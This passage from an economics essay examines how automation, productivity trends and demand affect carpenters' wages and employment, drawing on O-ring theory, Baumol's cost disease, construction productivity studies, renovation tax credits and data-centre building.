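Carpenters' average expertise score across 1980 and 2018 is −0.01, almost exactly the average for all jobs, and electricians' is 0.91. Electricians earned about 26% more an hour than carpenters in those two years. The direction of the pay gap fits the theory, but among construction workers and mechanics an extra standard deviation of expertise goes with only about 8% more pay. The difference in scores would therefore account for less than a third of the gap. Licences and unions may account for some of the rest.

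In its results on change over time, the paper groups carpenters with other construction workers and mechanics. The group's expertise rose only 0.002 standard deviations per decade, too little to distinguish from zero. Its real pay grew about 1% per decade, compared with 6% for all workers, and its share of employment fell. Changes in expertise explain almost none of this, at least by the paper's measure.

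The measure may be bad at recognising manual skill. Among the paper's examples of removed tasks, a horseshoer's forging of a steel bar into a shoe scores −0.06, while a vehicle tester's job of putting a pass or fail sticker on a car scores 2.42, even though forging takes more skill. Autor and Thompson admit that their measure also works poorly for managers, because plain phrases such as "prepare plans" score low. A carpenter's hardest work, such as hanging a door in a crooked frame, can also be described in short, common words, and the description leaves out the tacit knowledge that makes up most of the skill.

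Carpentry since 2000 doesn't resemble either of the clerk occupations. The number of full-time carpenters fell by about a quarter and real pay hardly changed, whereas the theory predicts that pay and numbers move in opposite directions. Losing tasks outright fits somewhat better, since it goes with fewer jobs and no gain in pay. Builders who buy ready-made components move work off the site, whether it is hard or easy.

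### When every step has to work

The expertise model assumes that everyone who qualifies for a job does it equally well, which seems unlikely in carpentry. A second argument is based on the quality of the work, and it better explains why an expert craftsperson might earn more than an average one.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer argued that some products are valuable only if every step in making them goes right. The qualities of the steps multiply together, so one bad step reduces the value of the good ones.

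A staircase is a fair example. Suppose it takes five steps, and the finished stairs are worth $10,000 if all five go right and nothing otherwise. In a workshop that does everything by hand, four of the steps each go right 90% of the time, so all four succeed about 66% of the time. The fifth is fitting the stairs on site. An average carpenter gets this right 80% of the time and an expert 95%, so hiring the expert is worth:

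0.15 × 0.66 × $10,000 ≈ $980

Now a factory takes over the other four steps and gets each right 99% of the time, which makes all four succeed 96% of the time. Hiring the expert is now worth:

0.15 × 0.96 × $10,000 ≈ $1,440

The expert is now worth nearly 50% more, despite being no better at fitting, because good fitting is wasted less often.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to machines. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks and does each one better with more time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism and find that it can raise workers' income when automation is partial. Because of this effect, a machine can be worth using even if it does a task worse than a person would.

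How much worse follows from the set-up, which *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economics of exposure to AI, explains step by step. If a job has n tasks and machines take over k of them, the total output rises when:

machine's quality > worker's old quality × ((n − k) ÷ n)^((n − k) ÷ k)

With four tasks and one machine, the right-hand side is 0.75³, or about 0.42, so the machine has to reach only 42% of the worker's old quality. This threshold is very low because of the assumption that a third more time makes a task a third better. That may be roughly true of sanding a handrail, but another hour's work doesn't improve a door that already closes properly.

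Gans and Goldfarb point out that if tasks depend on each other in this way, forecasts that add up the share of tasks machines can do will exaggerate job losses. The 2018 forecast for construction did this when it treated 50% of carpenters' work as 50% of carpenters' jobs.

The O-ring argument fits some parts of carpentry better than others. A stair with one wrong riser is dangerous, and a badly sealed window can rot the wall around it. But plasterboard hides a slightly crooked stud, and trim exists partly to hide gaps. If the argument held across the trade, better factory parts should have widened the pay gap between the best carpenters and the rest. Among employed carpenters, that gap instead narrowed slightly between 2006 and 2025, though the figures leave out the self-employed, who may have done better.

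### When the job comes apart

Both arguments depend on one person keeping all the tasks that machines don't take. But employers can divide those tasks among several people, as nineteenth-century contractors did when they hired inexperienced workers.

Economists have recently started to model this. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that employers pay for jobs, not tasks, so AI's effect on a job depends on how costly it is to separate the task AI can do from the rest. Separation is costly for a remodeller's many small tasks and much less so for hanging board on a large site. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a firm may keep the top job whole but abolish the role of the less expert worker who did the automated task. In the invented town, the firm would keep the person who does layout and dismiss the helper who sawed.

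Learning is another reason to keep tasks together. According to *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, doing one task can make a person better at related ones, so workers may keep doing work a machine could do to stay good at the rest. Apprentices have a similar problem, because they often learn the hard tasks by doing the easy ones. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships and similar schemes to make up for any entry-level work that is lost, provided that skilled workers remain valuable enough to justify the cost of training them.

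The single scale of difficulty is also a problem. Freund and Mann give each worker a mix of skills at different tasks, which is closer to how building crews work. One carpenter may be excellent at layout and clumsy at fitting, while another is the reverse. A layout machine would put the first out of work and make the second much more employable, even if both earned the same before.

In the O-ring model, each machine that takes over a task makes the remaining human work more valuable, so the machine that takes the last task eliminates the job when it is most valuable. One reader of the essay on AI and jobs summed up its message to workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Employers also have more reason to pay for that last machine. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains that a firm that spends $10 million to automate one of a worker's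 twenty tasks still needs the worker for the other nineteen, but if only one task is left, the same money saves the whole wage.

The essay therefore treats lorry drivers as more at risk than management consultants. Within the building trades, the same reasoning puts drywall hangers at more risk than remodellers. A machine that could hang board reliably would do most of a drywall hanger's job but only a few hours of a remodeller's weekly work. Drywall crews became fast by specialising, which may also have made them easier to replace.

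The period when people and machines work best together can also be short. In chess, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat both the best players and the best programs, until the programs improved to the point where the human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson use this example to ask which partnerships will last, and they have no general answer.

Their formal model is too optimistic about employment after an occupation loses its last expert task. It predicts that pay drops but employment rises, because it assumes that some simple work only people can do always remains. The telephone operators had no such work left. Plasterers are a closer example for the building trades. When drywall removed the need for their skill on new walls, the model would have predicted many new, lower-paid plasterers, but a different group of workers put up the walls.

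## How productivity elsewhere raises the price of craft work

Machines can raise a carpenter's pay without taking over any of the carpenter's tasks, if they raise pay in other jobs the carpenter could take. The American economist William Baumol worked out this idea with William Bowen while they were studying why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. They published it in 1966 in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*, and economists now call the effect cost disease.

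Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, extended the idea to the whole economy. One of his examples is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour to perform. Critics and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce this. Musicians' pay still has to rise when other people's does, or fewer people will become musicians, so concerts cost more to put on even though the performances haven't changed.

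### Chairs and doors

Baumol's model has two sectors. Output per hour of work grows steadily in one of them, which is roughly manufacturing, and stays the same in the other. Workers can move between the two, so they earn the same wage in both. Baumol also ignored every cost except labour. The price of anything is then the hours it takes multiplied by the hourly wage, and the wage cancels out when two prices are compared:

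price of hanging a door ÷ price of a chair = hours per door ÷ hours per chair

Suppose a factory worker makes a chair in one hour, a carpenter hangs a door in two, and both earn $20 an hour. The chair costs $20 in labour and the door costs $40, as much as two chairs. New machinery then cuts the time for a chair to half an hour. Baumol assumed that wages rise as fast as output per hour in the improving sector, so factory pay goes up to $40 an hour. Few carpenters will keep hanging doors for $20 an hour if a factory pays twice as much, so contractors have to pay $40 as well. A chair still costs $20, but hanging a door now costs $80, as much as four chairs, although the carpenter works no better or faster than before.

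Even if wages had stayed at $20 instead of doubling, the door would have cost as much as four chairs, because the chair would have fallen to $10 and the door would have stayed at $40.

The price of hanging a door now buys more chairs than it did before the new machinery, but a factory worker still has to work two hours to pay it. Customers whose pay hasn't kept up have to work longer, so someone whose pay has risen from $20 to $25 an hour now has to work more than three hours. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023), a review of the theory, raises the question of what could be done for poorer people who can no longer afford such services as incomes grow more unequal.

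Most carpentry jobs also include materials, which slow the rise in price. If the door takes two hours to make in a factory, making and hanging it cost as much as four chairs at first. When factory work becomes twice as fast, making the door takes one hour and hanging it still takes two. The finished job then costs $120, or six chairs, so its price in chairs has risen by half instead of doubling.

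### Whether carpenters get more work

A higher price for carpentry could bring carpenters more work or less. Suppose 25 of the town's 100 workers hang doors and 75 make chairs, each working 40 hours a week. After the new machinery arrives, the number of carpenters depends on what customers do with their higher pay.

| | Doors hung a week | Chairs made a week | Carpenters | Share of spending that goes on doors |
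|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machinery | 500 | 3,000 | 25 | 25% |
| Customers buy fewer doors | 400 | 6,400 | 20 | 20% |
| Customers buy the same number of doors | 500 | 6,000 | 25 | 25% |
| Purchases of doors grow as fast as purchases of chairs | 800 | 4,800 | 40 | 40% |

If customers buy the same number of doors, they pay twice as much for them, but their incomes have doubled too. The share of spending on doors stays at a quarter, and so does the share of workers who hang them. Carpentry's share of both grows only if customers buy more doors as they get richer, despite the higher price.

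The last row of the table shows the case that worried Baumol. Factory workers make chairs twice as fast, but the town gets only 60% more chairs and doors because so many people have moved into carpentry. If the time to make a chair halves again, the town gets 43% more of each, and 57 of its 100 workers are carpenters. Baumol proved that growth slows towards zero if the two sectors' outputs keep the same ratio.

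He didn't expect customers to behave this way with every craft. He thought people would keep paying for education, but wrote that fine hand-worked furniture had already become a luxury and that amateurs would increasingly take over crafts such as woodworking. He also thought that large, stately houses had almost disappeared because they cost so much to run.

### Nordhaus's test

The economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), using data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. For each percentage point by which an industry's annual productivity growth lagged, its prices rose nearly one percentage point a year faster. The lagging industries' real output also shrank relative to the rest of the economy. The price results support Baumol's theory, but the output results suggest that customers often buy less when a lagging industry's prices rise, as in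 the second row of the table.

Wages in an industry depended little on its own productivity. Where productivity rose quickly, most of the gains went to customers as lower prices. Workers in industries with slow productivity growth therefore got raises without producing more, as Baumol assumed, but their raises were no larger than other workers'.

Errors in the data can produce the same price pattern. Statisticians usually estimate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by a price index. Suppose sales double while prices really rise by 50%, so output grows by a third. If the index wrongly shows prices rising by 80%, output seems to have grown by only 11%. The industry then appears to have both fast-rising prices and weak productivity growth, as the theory predicts. Nordhaus also found the effect when he looked separately at industries whose output is easier to measure, but construction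 is one of the hardest industries to measure.

### How productive builders are

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reported that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Value added is what builders produce minus what they buy from other firms, adjusted for inflation. Manufacturing productivity rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020. Construction productivity had grown faster than that of the whole economy in the 1950s and for much of the 1960s, when power saws and drywall were spreading.

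The measured fall in construction productivity depends on the price index. From 1970, the index for construction rose by 5.47% a year and the index for the whole economy by 3.37%, so by 2020 building was about 2.7 times as expensive relative to other things as it had been in 1970. When Goolsbee and Syverson adjusted construction for general inflation instead, its productivity grew almost as fast as the rest of the economy's. They don't recommend this adjustment, because building prices may really have risen faster. But if statisticians used the same price index to calculate the fall in productivity, the rise in building prices isn't independent evidence for cost disease.

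Goolsbee and Syverson measured construction productivity by counting houses. In the early 1990s American builders completed 2.63 single-family houses a year for each employee, and in the five years to 2020 they completed 2.35. Houses became larger over that time, so floor area per employee rose by about 0.5% a year. Labour productivity in the whole economy grew four times as fast.

Counts of working hours also show little gain in construction productivity. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, cites a government study that found 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of labour in 1962 and 82 in 1969. Modern estimating guides imply about 86.5. This is surprising because factories now do more of the work before it reaches the site, which should have reduced the hours even if nobody on site worked faster.

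One possible explanation is that houses have improved in ways that floor area doesn't measure. New houses have more bathrooms, and in many places the frame has to resist stronger winds and earthquakes, so carpenters fit more metal ties. *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (Garcia and Molloy, 2023) examines how much such improvements could matter by using a builders' cost guide to price eight types of house in 1987 and 2019, holding details such as the kitchen worktop fixed. The average cost rose by 3.2% a year, the same as the official index for new houses, which suggests that the index is about right.

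They then made assumptions that favoured builders. If every new house in the 1980s had been of low quality and every one in the 2010s of high quality, the index would have exaggerated inflation by about 0.6 percentage points a year. Their most generous method put the exaggeration at 0.8 points for houses and less than 0.75 for construction as a whole. Adding the figure for construction as a whole to official productivity growth leaves productivity roughly flat from 1987 to 2019. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence, although the true figure could be somewhat worse because the assumptions were generous.

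Builders' productivity looks better in studies of single tasks. One team compared the labour needed for 200 construction tasks in 1976 and 1998 and found an average productivity gain of 31%, or about 1.2% a year. Potter looked at 40 tasks in guides from 1954, 1985 and 2003 and found no gain on average. The 31% gain is still consistent with flat productivity for whole houses if builders now have to do more tasks and the added ones are slow.

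The Bureau of Labor Statistics measured productivity only for the kinds of construction that had a matching price index. According to ENR's *Productivity Gains Found in New Data*, productivity grew by 1.1% a year for single-family houses and 3.7% for multi-family housing between 1987 and 2016. It grew by 5.3% a year for industrial buildings from 2006 to 2016, and was flat for roads. But these figures leave out the hours of subcontractors, who include many carpenters. The Bureau found that counting those hours usually lowers the growth rates, often by a lot.

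The latest figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025), show that productivity rose by 6.1% in single-family housing in 2024 and fell by 12.8% in multi-family housing. In industrial building, it rose by 45.7% in 2023. Builders can't have improved that much in a year, so much of the increase probably comes from how statisticians record large projects and subcontracted work. The figures also cover only four industries, which employ about an eighth of construction workers.

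Errors in counting workers probably don't explain the long decline either. The Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline* points out that official counts miss some subcontractors and undocumented immigrants. Including them would spread the same output over more people, so measured productivity would be lower.

Other rich countries have a milder version of the problem. Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction productivity fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries with data. It rose by an average of 0.4% a year across all 29, compared with 1.6% for their economies overall.

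### How much of the price rise is cost disease

Cost disease depends on the gap between the two sectors' productivity growth. Goldman Sachs' *Why Has Productivity in the US Construction Industry Stagnated?* puts average growth since 1965 at minus 0.6% a year for construction and 1.6% for the wider economy. If wages rise at the same rate everywhere, the price of building should rise about 2.2% a year faster than other prices. About 1.6 percentage points of this come from productivity growth elsewhere, which is Baumol's mechanism. The other 0.6 come from falling productivity in construction, which his model doesn't require. If Garcia and Molloy are right that construction productivity has been flat since 1987, cost disease explains nearly all of the gap in those years.

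Baumol went further and argued that an activity's productivity grows slowly because of its "technological structure", so efforts to stop its costs from rising bring only temporary relief. Construction is a weak example of this. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) found that the number of homes built per worker was flat from 1900 to 1940, rose rapidly until 1970 and then fell sharply. They blame local planning rules, which they argue keep projects and building firms too small to invest in better methods. They roughly estimate that American housebuilding firms would be about 60% more productive if they were as large as manufacturing firms, assuming that half the link between size and productivity is causal.

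The assumption about causation is a large one, but the boom is still hard to reconcile with a permanent limit. Carpentry also differs from music under Baumol's own distinction between services in which labour is the product, such as a concert, and goods whose buyers neither know nor care how much labour went into them, such as an air conditioner. A householder who wants a door hung is more like the buyer of an air conditioner, and would be happy for the job to take ten minutes. Carpentry is slow because it is hard to use machines on building sites, and a good enough machine could end its cost disease.

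Labour has taken a growing share of builders' revenue, as it should if cost disease is at work. In the example of the door, the carpenter's share of the total rises from half to two thirds. According to Goolsbee and Syverson, labour's share of builders' revenue rose from about 34% in the early 1950s to 42% in the late 2010s, while the share spent on materials and other purchases fell from about 60% to 49%. However, part of this change may have come from firms using fewer subcontractors, whose work the accounts treat as a purchase.

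House prices are a poor guide to the price of craft work. In Potter's figures, construction makes up about 60% of the price of a new American house, and labour is about half of that, so a 10% rise in building wages would add only about 3% to the price. Potter and Syverson (2025), in *Building Costs and House Prices*, found that building costs have never explained much of the movement in house prices, and that the link has weakened in recent decades.

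### Whether craft pay kept up

Cost disease predicts that carpenters' pay keeps pace with pay elsewhere, so it can't explain why their pay would rise faster. It also can't explain a growing premium for expert carpenters, because everyone in the model earns the same wage.

American construction workers earned more per hour than the average worker in 1973, but they had lost that lead by 2006. They did worse than the model predicts, because in the model wages move together. Strong unions had helped to create the lead, and the model does not include unions.

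Goolsbee and Syverson's figures seem to contradict this. They calculate that pay per construction worker grew 0.14 percentage points a year faster than pay per worker in the whole economy between 1950 and 2020. Their measure includes managers and office staff, employers' spending on benefits, and two thirds of the income of sole proprietors. It also covers a whole year's pay, so it rises if people lose fewer weeks to bad weather. The hourly figures are a better guide to what a craftsperson earns. Because Goolsbee and Syverson's figures are a better guide to the industry's labour costs, cost disease may describe those costs quite well even though it describes carpenters' wages badly.

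According to the Chicago Fed, construction workers' relative hourly pay rose throughout the 1960s, then began a long fall in the early 1970s. Productivity on building sites began to fall at about the same time. This is another difficulty for Baumol's model, in which a sector's own productivity has no effect on its pay because wages follow the rest of the economy. A single turning point is weak evidence against the model, especially as unions also weakened, but it fits at least as well with the simpler idea that builders can pay more when they get more done.

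Baumol recognised that wages in one activity could lag behind others, but thought the gap couldn't keep growing indefinitely unless the activity was disappearing. Whether it can depends on which jobs people can move to. A carpenter may be able to move to a factory or a warehouse, but would need years of study to move to a law firm. The Chicago Fed lists the growing pay premium for education among the reasons construction fell behind. Carpenters' pay should therefore follow the wages of other people without degrees, which may rise much more slowly than the average.

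Uneven pay growth changes who finds carpenters expensive, because customers whose pay rises faster than the carpenter's can afford the work more easily even as its price goes up. Suppose a carpenter and a graduate both start on $20 an hour, and the graduate's pay doubles while the carpenter's rises by a fifth, to $24. A two-hour job such as hanging a door now costs $48 instead of $40, but the graduate can pay for it with 1.2 hours' work instead of two.

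Carpenters' real pay has barely grown since 2000, so unless their work takes longer than it did then, their wages can have added little to its price. If householders now pay much more for carpentry, most of the increase must come from other things. These could include materials, insurance, the contractor's profit, or the rates of self-employed carpenters, who are not counted in the pay figures.

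## What customers buy when building gets cheaper and incomes rise

A better tool lowers only the labour part of a customer's bill, which limits how many extra orders carpenters can expect when they work faster. In the deck example, new tools cut 100 hours of carpentry to 80, so customers had to order 25% more decks to keep the same carpenters busy. Suppose each deck sells for $10,000, of which $4,000 pays for carpentry and the rest for timber, insurance and the contractor's other costs. Even if the contractor passes on the whole saving, the price falls by only 8%, to $9,200.

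The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let s be labour's share of the price, and suppose tools raise output per hour by a small amount, g%. The labour cost of each job falls by about g%, so the price falls by s × g%. How customers respond depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity they buy when the price falls by 1%. Orders therefore rise by e × s × g%, while each order takes about g% fewer hours:

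change in jobs ≈ (e × s − 1) × g%

Jobs grow only if e is greater than 1 ÷ s. Goolsbee and Syverson put labour's share of American builders' revenue at about 42% in the late 2010s, so 0.4 is a fair value for s. At that value, e must exceed 2.5. The table shows what happens when tools raise output per hour by 10%.

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in orders | Change in carpentry jobs |
|---|---|---|
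| 0.5 | +2% | −8% |
| 1 | +4% | −6% |
| 2.5 | +10% | 0 |
| 4 | +16% | +6% |

The threshold is higher for new houses, where labour is only about 30% of the price, so e would have to exceed 3.3. For a small repair that is 80% labour, e would have to exceed only 1.25. If customers are equally sensitive to price in both, faster tools are therefore more likely to reduce jobs in building new houses than in repair work.

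The rule assumes that wages stay the same and that customers get the whole saving. If the builder keeps the saving, the price doesn't fall and jobs shrink by the full g%. Something like this probably happened while the owners of the planing-machine patent collected royalties. Cheaper materials are better for carpenters, because they lower the price of the work without reducing the hours it takes. If timber and fixings make up half the price and get 10% cheaper, the price falls by 5%, and even customers with an elasticity of 0.5 order 2.5% more work. This doesn't apply to a door that arrives already hung in its frame, because the factory has done some of the carpentry.

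### Cotton, steel and cars

In *AI and Jobs* (2018), James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, derived the rule for an industry in which labour makes up the whole price. In that case, jobs grow whenever e is above 1. He wanted to explain why American textile, steel and car factories added workers for decades while their machines were improving fast, then cut jobs as the machines kept improving. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills needed more than three times as much labour. The makers of cotton and synthetic cloth still employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but by 2011 they employed 16,000.

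Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes, and each fall in price adds new uses, such as spare shirts and curtains. Once the family has all the cloth it wants, a further fall in price barely increases sales.

A made-up example shows how this makes employment rise and then fall. A town would use 1,000 yards of cloth a year if cloth were free. The average yard is worth $10 to its user, and a few are worth far more. These values follow an exponential curve, one of the shapes for which Bessen proves the pattern. The only cost is weavers' pay, at $20 an hour.

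| Hours to make a yard | Price of a yard | Yards sold | Price elasticity | Hours of weaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40 | 18 | 4 | 37 |
| 1 | $20 | 135 | 2 | 135 |
| ½ | $10 | 368 | 1 | 184 |
| ¼ | $5 | 607 | 0.5 | 152 |
| ⅛ | $2.50 | 779 | 0.25 | 97 |

The weavers' tools get twice as fast at every step. The first two improvements create work, and the next two remove about half of it.

Bessen fitted a similar curve to the real industries and estimated the elasticity at each end of the record.

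| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The curves fit the consumption figures very closely, but a flexible curve can follow almost any smooth trend over a century or two. The estimates also depend on the shape Bessen assumed and leave out competing products. Employment fell below the model's predictions once imports took part of the textile and steel markets. The general pattern is still convincing, since it is hard to see how mills could have hired so many people for so long if customers had not responded strongly to lower prices.

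Demand can protect workers only while machines do part of the job. Bessen looked at the 271 occupations in the 1950 census and found only one, lift operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Automation was usually partial, and in the journal version of the study, *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen expects partial automation to move people between industries more than to cause mass unemployment.

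The price of carpentry has never fallen as cotton's did. After inflation, cloth became roughly a thousand times cheaper between 1810 and 2011, whereas building has become more expensive relative to other things since 1970. If Garcia and Molloy are right that productivity across the construction industry has been flat since 1987, better tools could not have created or destroyed many building jobs overall in that period, whatever the elasticity of demand, though they may have done so in particular trades.

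### What discounts did to renovation

Finland and Sweden refund part of the labour cost when a household hires someone to renovate its home, which is close to an experiment on how customers respond to cheaper building work. Customers face much the same choice as if carpenters had become faster, except that taxpayers fund the saving.

Finland refunded 60% of the labour cost through the customer's income tax, up to a limit, and in January 2009 it raised the limit from €1,150 to €3,000. A customer who hired €5,000 of labour got €1,850 more than before. *Does Household Tax Credit Increase Demand and Employment in the Service Sector?* (Harju, Jysmä and colleagues, 2021) compared the monthly sales of Finnish renovation firms with those of similar firms in car sales, car repair and logistics. Sales in the two groups had moved together before the change, but afterwards the renovation firms' sales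 ended up about 9% lower relative to the other group. Claims for the refund still rose, so many customers were probably claiming for work they would have bought anyway.

Harju and colleagues infer that demand for such services responds little to price. They urge caution because the recession hit in the same year and may have hurt builders more than garages. The test also seems weak for other reasons. The higher limit changed nothing for anyone whose labour bill was under about €1,900. The refund came later, through the tax system, and the researchers' survey found that many Finns did not know the rules, so customers were much less likely to notice it than a lower price on a builder's quotation.

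Sweden avoids the delay by having the firm take the discount off the bill. But the Swedish National Audit Office concluded in *Lowering the ceiling for tax deduction on home repair services* (2023) that people would have bought a large part of the subsidised work anyway, since householders can seldom do their own wiring or plumbing. The scheme cost the government about SEK 10 billion in a single year. It brought in about SEK 1.3 billion of extra tax revenue, mostly because customers bought less undeclared work.

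Trade bodies disagree and point to more recent changes. Sweden raised the discount from 30% to 50% of the labour cost from 12 May to the end of 2025, according to Statistics Sweden's *Treatment of changed ROT tax deduction in the CPI* (2025). A customer with a labour bill of SEK 100,000 paid 50,000 instead of 70,000. The Finnish Commerce Federation's *The increase in the tax credit for household expenses will speed up* (2026) reports that the number of renovations then quickly increased. That is believable, but the higher discount was temporary, which gave people a reason to bring forward work they had planned for the next year. A permanent price cut would probably have a smaller effect.

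*The household tax deduction is important for Finns* (Confederation of Finnish Construction Industries, 2026) describes a survey in which 31% of firms said they had cut jobs after Finland made its refund less generous. Layoffs were most common in cleaning and care. Almost half of Finns also said they would buy more services if the refund were larger. If the earlier study is right, such answers are a poor guide to behaviour. People in that study also expected the refund to change how much they bought, but the tax records showed hardly any effect.

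This evidence doesn't establish the price elasticity of renovation, but an elasticity of 2.5 would have produced a surge in sales that was hard to miss, even in a recession. For a €10,000 job that was half labour, the higher Finnish limit cut the customer's cost from €8,850 to €7,000, or by about a fifth. At an elasticity of 2.5, customers should have ordered at least 50% more of these jobs. Lower prices alone will therefore rarely increase the number of carpenters. When their numbers grow, it is more likely because customers have become richer or more numerous, or because their houses have worn out.

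### Richer customers and older houses

American homeowners spent $376 billion on improvements in 2025, nearly as much as the $419 billion spent on building new single-family houses, according to *2026 Housing Trends* (2026) from NARI, the remodellers' trade association. Spending on improvements depends heavily on who owns the houses.

In 2023, the fifth of homeowners with the lowest incomes, below $37,500, spent an average of $3,100 on improvements and maintenance, while the highest fifth, with incomes above $172,000, spent $10,900, according to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies' *Improving America's Housing 2025* (2025). HIRI's *Analysis of the American Housing Survey* (2025) reports that the top 20% of earners account for half of all spending. The Harvard averages imply a share closer to 37%, so the two sources probably define their groups or their spending differently.

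These figures put a rough upper limit on the income elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when income rises by 1%. The highest fifth spent 3.5 times as much as the lowest, but had at least 4.6 times the income. The elasticity is therefore about 0.8 at most, and the true value must be lower, because the two groups' average incomes are further apart than the bracket limits. Among rural American households, a 1% rise in income by itself brings only about 0.37% more spending on home improvement. Richer people also buy more expensive houses, which cost more to maintain, so the full effect of getting richer is probably larger.

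An elasticity below 1 means that as people get richer, they spend more on renovation but a smaller share of their income. If the rural figure held everywhere, a 10% rise in incomes would add 3.7% to spending. By the rule for better tools, with s at 0.4 and e at 0.5, a gain of less than 5% in output per hour would be enough to cancel the jobs created by the extra spending.

Wealth seems to matter as well as income. Between 2019 and 2023, rising house prices added more than $125,000 to the average American owner's home equity, and spending on remodelling grew by 27% after inflation. The number of full-time employed carpenters rose by only about 8% over the same years. Some of the extra spending went to other trades and self-employed carpenters, and some to materials, whose prices rose sharply. Harvard expected remodelling spending to stay above $600 billion in 2025, close to its record, yet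 carpenters lost jobs that year.

The age of houses is a steadier reason to hire someone. The median owner-occupied home in the United States was 31 years old in 2003 and 42 years old in 2023. In 2023, owners of homes built before 1940 spent about $6,700 on work to their homes, compared with about $4,500 for homes built in the 2010s. But Schneider's *Aging Properties Need Home Improvements; Many Homeowners Can't Afford Them* shows, with figures from the same Harvard centre, that many owners lack the money for the work their old houses need.

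| Homeowners, by income | Average spending, all homes | Average spending, homes built before 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | $3,100 | $3,400 |
| Highest group | $10,900 | $12,700 |

Among owners of older houses, those with the highest incomes spent $1,800 more than the average for their income group, and those with the lowest incomes spent $300 more. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia estimated that a third of owner-occupied homes needed at least one repair in 2022, at a total cost of $98 billion. This looks like the unmet demand that once made cotton so sensitive to price, but owners pay for about three quarters of improvement projects mainly out of savings, and a family with no savings can't afford a $3,600 repair even at 8% off. Grants or loans would probably bring carpenters more of this work than faster tools would.

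Older houses also lead owners to spend more on replacements. Before the crash of 2008, owners spent about equally on replacing essential parts, such as roofs, windows and heating, and on optional projects, such as new kitchens. Replacements now take about half of improvement spending and optional projects about 30%. Replacement work is safer in a recession because owners can't put off fixing a leaking roof for long, but much of it goes to roofers and heating engineers. Kitchens, extra rooms, porches, decks and garages, which involve a lot of carpentry, made up about 22% of improvement spending in 2023.

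Baumol's forecast that amateurs would take over woodworking doesn't seem to fit home improvement. Do-it-yourself projects fell from about a quarter of home improvement spending in the mid-2000s to 16% in 2023. These figures exaggerate the shift to professionals, because do-it-yourself spending counts only materials, so any rise in contractors' rates shrinks its share. The ageing of homeowners probably explains part of the rest. Owners aged 65 and over accounted for 27% of improvement spending in 2023, up from 14% twenty years earlier. They spent 88% of their money on professional projects, compared with 76% for owners under 35.

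### Good work and handwork

Richer customers also buy better work. Owners who spent at least $50,000 accounted for 44% of all improvement spending in 2023, and a customer paying that much for a staircase or a fitted library is unlikely to accept visible gaps. Higher incomes can therefore raise demand for expert carpenters even when the number of jobs stays the same.

Customers may pay the higher price for two reasons. They may want a skilled result, such as cabinets that meet a crooked wall without a gap, and care little about how the carpenter achieved it. Or they may want something a person made by hand, and would pay less for an identical object from a machine. To separate the two, a researcher can offer buyers two objects that look and perform the same and tell them that one is handmade. If buyers pay extra for that one, they are paying for the fact that a person made it. If they pay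 more only when they can see or feel a difference, they are paying for the result.

Demand for skilled results protects carpenters only until a machine can match those results, because a customer who wants perfect joints will be as happy with a robot that cuts them. A preference for work done by people would survive such a robot, and might even grow if machine-made perfection became cheap. But it can support only work that customers notice and care about, and few people would pay extra for hand-sawn studs behind their plasterboard.

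The rebuilt roof of Notre-Dame in Paris is a rare case of people paying for handwork that visitors don't see. A fire in April 2019 destroyed the medieval oak frame, which was hidden above the stone vaults. Steel or machine-sawn timber could have held up the new roof, but French carpenters rebuilt the frame in oak and squared many of the beams with axes, as their predecessors had done. Donors gave more than €800 million for the whole restoration, and the cathedral reopened in December 2024.

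Only part of that was a taste for handwork. Supporters of hewing argue that an axe follows the grain and so makes a stronger beam than a saw. The donors were also paying for a national monument, and most would probably have given money for a roof of sawn oak. Still, the project shows that a faster tool doesn't displace craftspeople when their method is part of what the customer wants. Such work can employ some of a country's best carpenters, but most homeowners want a dry roof at a reasonable price.

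### Data centres

The newest demand comes from technology companies, which have been building AI data centres rapidly in 2025 and 2026. They are much less sensitive to building costs than householders, because the computers inside a data centre cost far more than the walls around them and a month's delay leaves expensive equipment idle. A contractor can therefore pay building workers well above the usual rate with little risk of losing the order. For the same reason, cheaper carpentry would not lead anyone to build more data centres.

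Carpenters do a limited share of the work on data centres. They build the moulds for concrete foundations and put up partitions and ceilings, but a data centre is mainly a large shell full of power and cooling equipment, and electricians and pipefitters work most of the skilled hours inside it. The data-centre boom may help explain why builders compete so hard for electricians while the number of employed carpenters is falling.

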